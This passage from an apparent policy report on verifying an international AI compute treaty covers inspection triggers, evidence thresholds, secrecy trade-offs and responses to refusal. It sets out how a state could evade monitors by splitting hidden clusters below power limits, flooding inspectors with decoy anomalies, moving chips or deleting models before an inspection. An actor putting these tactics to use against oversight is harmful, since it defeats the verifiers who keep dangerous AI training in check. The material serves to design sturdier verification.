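A prover that knows the limit for triggering an inspection can stay below it. Suppose unexplained power use of more than 5 megawatts (MW) in a building triggers an inspection. A prover could split a 15 MW hidden cluster among four buildings that use less than 4 MW each, and none would be inspected on that basis.

Random inspections can make this riskier. If each unexplained reading between 3 and 5 MW had a 20% chance of triggering an inspection, the four buildings would have a 59% chance of at least one inspection. The verifier could also set a limit on the total unexplained power in a region.

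A prover could instead create many harmless anomalies to hide a real violation. With 60 decoys and 20 visits a year, inspectors choosing at random would have only a 33% chance of visiting the real site. A rival could also misuse the trigger, for example by tampering with a company's meters so that inspectors had to enter its data centre.

Even without any trickery, false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. At the hypothetical rates used earlier for ten sites in each of 20 states, inspecting a site after a single flag would lead to 49 needless inspections a year. Under a safer design, an anomaly would automatically trigger a request for an explanation by a fixed deadline. An inspection would follow only if the answer was late or independent evidence contradicted it. No government would have to make an accusation, and a written explanation would resolve most innocent anomalies.

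### Assurance and secrecy

The Soviet Union had a reason to resist inspections even if it planned no secret tests, because inspectors could also spy. Daley's *Proving the Negative* uses the dispute to explain a problem that AI would make worse: the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit later. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem is why arms control is rare.

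According to Daley, the difficulties make one another worse. A power meter fast enough to detect training would also show a rival when a developer started a large run and how long it lasted. Better AI analysis could extract more from the same readings, so the prover might insist on a slower meter. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand even more access.

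Nobody has measured how strong this effect on incentives would be. Managed access would partly address it. An instrument that reports only whether a certain kind of radiation is present reveals very little, and the sealed-off auditing systems described earlier would likewise release only a short result. If both sides trusted the instrument, better analysis would not have to reveal more secrets. Secrets are harder to protect during a search for a hidden cluster, because inspectors have to enter the building.

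Inspectors are another risk, because one who understood what they saw could be very valuable to a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. An agreement could bar inspectors from working for AI companies for several years, but they would then need much higher pay.

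An accusing state may also have secrets to protect, because a request for an inspection under the test-ban treaty must include all the data it relies on, which could reveal how good the state's satellites are. A government whose best evidence comes from a secret source might prefer to say nothing. An AI verifier could let a small group of cleared experts examine such evidence, but the accused state would then have to trust those experts.

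### What inspectors could check, and how quickly it could disappear

Digital evidence is much easier to destroy than traces of a nuclear explosion. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A prover could copy it to another site in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the original was encrypted, the prover could then make it unreadable almost immediately by deleting the key.

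Chips take longer to move, since a cluster of 10,000 would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Under the test-ban timetable, the prover could have almost nine days between hearing of the request and the start of the inspection, enough to empty the building at six servers an hour. The chemical weapons rules allow as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country's point of entry. To finish in that time, the prover would have to remove more than 100 servers an hour.

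The removal times below are rough estimates.

| What inspectors could check | What it could show | How quickly a prover could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Models, code and logs | What the chips did | Seconds to hours |
| Chips and serial numbers | Whether the missing chips are there | Days |
| Cables between servers | Whether the chips could train one model together | Days |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | The largest cluster the building could hold | Weeks or months |
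| Staff | Who worked there, and on what | Staff can leave or keep quiet, but they still remember |

Inspectors who arrive late may therefore find an empty hall with 15 MW of cooling. That would be suspicious, but it would not show what the chips had been used for. Inspectors would learn more if the verifier already held hashes to check the site's records against.

The agreement could also require the prover to stop moving equipment and deleting data as soon as it receives an inspection request, while satellites monitor the roads. At sites the verifier already knows about, inspectors could be present all the time. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. For 13 years, they watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

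The test-ban treaty also doesn't require any state to accept two inspections at once. In an AI agreement, that rule would let a prover with several hidden sites move chips away from one while inspectors were busy at another. An AI verifier would need to be able to visit several buildings on the same day.

### A ladder of responses

An inspection is only one possible response to ambiguous findings, which Baker and colleagues address in an appendix. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, seek more intrusive access, call for a precautionary pause and finally recommend partial penalties. Each step harms an innocent state more than the one before, so each should require stronger evidence.

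A simple formula connects the two. Let B be the benefit of a step if there is a violation, and C the harm it does if there is none. The step is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is greater than

C ÷ (B + C)

The ratios below are invented. Governments would have to negotiate the real ones.

| Step | Harm if innocent : benefit if guilty | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 1 : 19 | 5% |
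| Focused investigation | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| More intrusive access | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Precautionary pause | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Partial penalties | 19 : 1 | 95% |

In the earlier example of a suspected hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the probability of a violation rises from 2% to 11% when the supply-chain records show that chips are missing. The secretariat privately asks the state where the chips are, and the state replies that the deliveries are late. The secretariat checks this with the shipping companies.

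A satellite then finds the unexplained warm building. Together with clean attestation from the declared sites, this brings the probability to 37%, which is enough for a focused investigation. The secretariat requests the customs files for the missing batch, interviews the server maker's staff and asks for a fast power reading from the building's grid connection. Suppose the reading shows a cycle that repeats about once a second, a pattern four times as probable with a hidden training cluster as without one. That raises the probability to 70%, and the secretariat asks to enter the building.

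Inside, inspectors find 6,000 AI chips with serial numbers from the missing batch. The state says it uses them for weather forecasting and forgot to declare them. The inspectors have established that the cluster was undeclared, but they don't know whether it was used for a forbidden training run. Suppose analysts put the probability of such a run at 85%. This is high enough for a pause, so the state switches off the chips and both sides seal the storage while experts examine it.

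Pausing 6,000 chips for 30 days would cost an innocent owner about $8.6 million at a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The test-ban organisation reimburses an inspected state for the costs of hosting the team, and an AI agreement could also cover computing time lost in a mistaken pause. If compensation halved the harm to an innocent state, the probability needed to justify a pause would fall from 80% to 67%.

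Partial penalties would apply only to what the inspectors had established. For the undeclared chips, the state might lose the right to move any chips without an inspector present. Penalties for illegal training would have to wait until the storage had been examined. Governments would make these decisions, as they would under the test-ban treaty. The treaty's Executive Council can ask a state to correct a problem by a deadline, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). If the state fails, the conference of all members can suspend the state's rights under the treaty.

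A ladder can also be too slow. If clarification takes two days, the investigation takes 14, and inspectors start work nine days later, the process takes 25 days, more than a quarter of the length of a 90-day training run. Every step therefore needs a deadline, and very strong early evidence should let the verifier skip a step. If a credible insider report were added to the evidence of the missing chips and the warm building, the probability would already be 90%, and spending two weeks collecting customs files would make little sense.

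### What a refusal should imply

A state might refuse to let inspectors in because it is hiding a violation, or because the building contains a military secret unrelated to AI training. The more often compliant states would refuse, the weaker a refusal is as evidence of a violation.

Suppose the verifier asks to enter the warm building when the probability of a violation is 70%. All the rates below are invented.

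| The state's response | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses entry to an ordinary commercial building | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Refuses entry to a military laboratory | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Refuses entry and every alternative | 70% | 5% | 97% |

The last row shows why the test-ban treaty's duty to offer another way of showing compliance is useful. An innocent state with a real secret can usually offer an alternative, such as letting inspectors meter the power cable, admitting a team from a third country, or having a random sample of the chips sign reports. If the parties agreed on a list of such alternatives in advance, a state that rejected all of them would have little excuse.

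If the agreement made refusing an inspection a violation by itself, the verifier would not have to prove what was in the building. But the penalty for refusing would have to be nearly as severe as the penalty for secret training, or a guilty state would always refuse.
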